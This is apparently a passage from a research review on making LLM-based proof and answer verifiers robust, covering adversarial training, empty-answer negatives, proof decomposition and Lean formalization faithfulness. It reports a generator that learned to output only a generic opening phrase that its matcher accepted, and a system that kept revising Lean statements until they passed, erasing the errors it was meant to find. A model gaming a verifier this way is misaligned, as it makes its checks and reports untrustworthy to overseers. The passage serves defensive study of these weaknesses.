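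Adversarial training covers only the errors that the rewriter learns to make. The trained model still accepted solutions that used a theorem without meeting its conditions, such as one that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms didn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the rewriter had trouble producing such errors. The labels can also be wrong, because a program labels each rewritten step by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. If it marks a sound but unusual step as wrong, the process reward model learns to score the familiar form higher.

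### Adding empty answers as negative examples

If researchers know a weakness, they can add examples of it to the training data. Zhao, Liu and colleagues did this for answer matchers in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), after a generator learned to write only a generic opening phrase and its matcher kept accepting it. They tested several matchers with ten responses that had no content, some just a punctuation mark. Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model, accepted these 66.8% of the time.

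To make a more robust matcher, the researchers had a model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled it incorrect. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model. An existing matcher built from the same model and the same ordinary examples falsely accepted the ten responses 1.1% of the time on average and 11.5% in the worst case. The new matcher's rates were 0.1% and 2.9%. None of the ten responses appeared in the added data, so the new matcher hadn't just memorized them. It agreed with human judgments almost as well as the existing matcher did, so it hadn't simply become stricter.

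The existing matcher was already fairly robust, so most of the difference from the general model comes from ordinary training on correctness labels. Zhao and colleagues tested only fixed responses with no content and left tests of misleading phrases at the end of a solution for future work. A generator might still find another pattern with high exposure, as happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked one. ProofVerifier's refusals and empty answers serve the same purpose for proofs, but a verifier can't learn from them how to find a gap in a real argument.

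Reasoning and voting did not reliably make up for weaker training data. When Zhao and colleagues had the general model reason in writing and took a majority vote of five, its false acceptance rate on grade-school problems rose from 87.6% to 95.5%. Leaving the question out of the prompt reduced the rate to zero. That suits verifiers that only match answers, but a verifier that judges proofs needs the question because it specifies what must be proved.

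### Checking a proof in parts

A verifier given only one lemma can't be influenced by how finished the rest of the proof looks. Barkallah and colleagues have a model rewrite a proof as separate parts, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check each part in turn. One flawed proof shows that a set can't contain both d and −d, but later treats this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2. The checker caught the mistake because the earlier result was stated exactly, next to the argument that misused it.

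With eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify's competition problems, this method wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof than ordinary reading, and both methods found about 90% of the errors. Barkallah and colleagues designed it mainly because models do worse on long inputs, and they didn't test whether it reduces reliance on surface cues.

Rewriting can change the proof, so the model also compares the new version with the original and corrects any differences. Without this comparison, the method performed worse, but still better than ordinary reading.

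Huang and colleagues' method needs no rewriting, because it divides the original proof into halves and then quarters. On 1,000 graded solutions, it raised GPT-5-mini's TNR from about 66% to 82% but lowered its TPR from 92% to 85%. They also tested it in a system that revises proofs, using Gemini 3 Pro on the six problems of the 2025 IMO. The system scored 22 of 42 points, compared with 13 for the model alone and 17 for a version that checked the whole proof 12 times, which used about a third more tokens. This suggests that checking a proof in smaller parts works better than checking the whole proof repeatedly, but six problems are too few to be firm evidence.

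### Does the formal statement mean the same thing?

Polished writing can't affect whether Lean accepts a proof, but Lean checks only the formal version of a theorem, which may differ from what the writer meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The theorem implicitly assumes that the set isn't empty. A formal version that leaves out this condition is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. Lean would therefore reject any proof of it. In a small trial with graduate-level analysis, 19% of the formal statements differed in meaning from the originals.

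A bad translation can also make a theorem too easy to prove. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of formal statements of mathematical problems, notes that when Lean subtracts natural numbers, it returns zero if the result would be negative. So 3 − 5 is 0, and Lean accepts a proof of the false claim that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often such problems occur in 227 university-level statements. Lean accepted the form of 87.2% of their system's translations, but two language-model judges agreed that the meaning was right in only 57.7% of cases. The true share of faithful translations is probably somewhat higher, because the judges rarely passed a wrong translation but rejected some correct ones. Giving the system Lean's error messages increased the number of statements Lean accepted, but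 nearly half of the extra statements failed the test of meaning.

If a generator writes its whole proof in Lean, people need to compare only the theorem and its definitions with the original problem, but when a verifier uses Lean to judge a proof in ordinary prose, every step has to be translated faithfully. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs by translating them into Lean, mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, that made Lean reject the statement. The system kept revising the statement until Lean accepted it, which corrected the mistake it was supposed to find.
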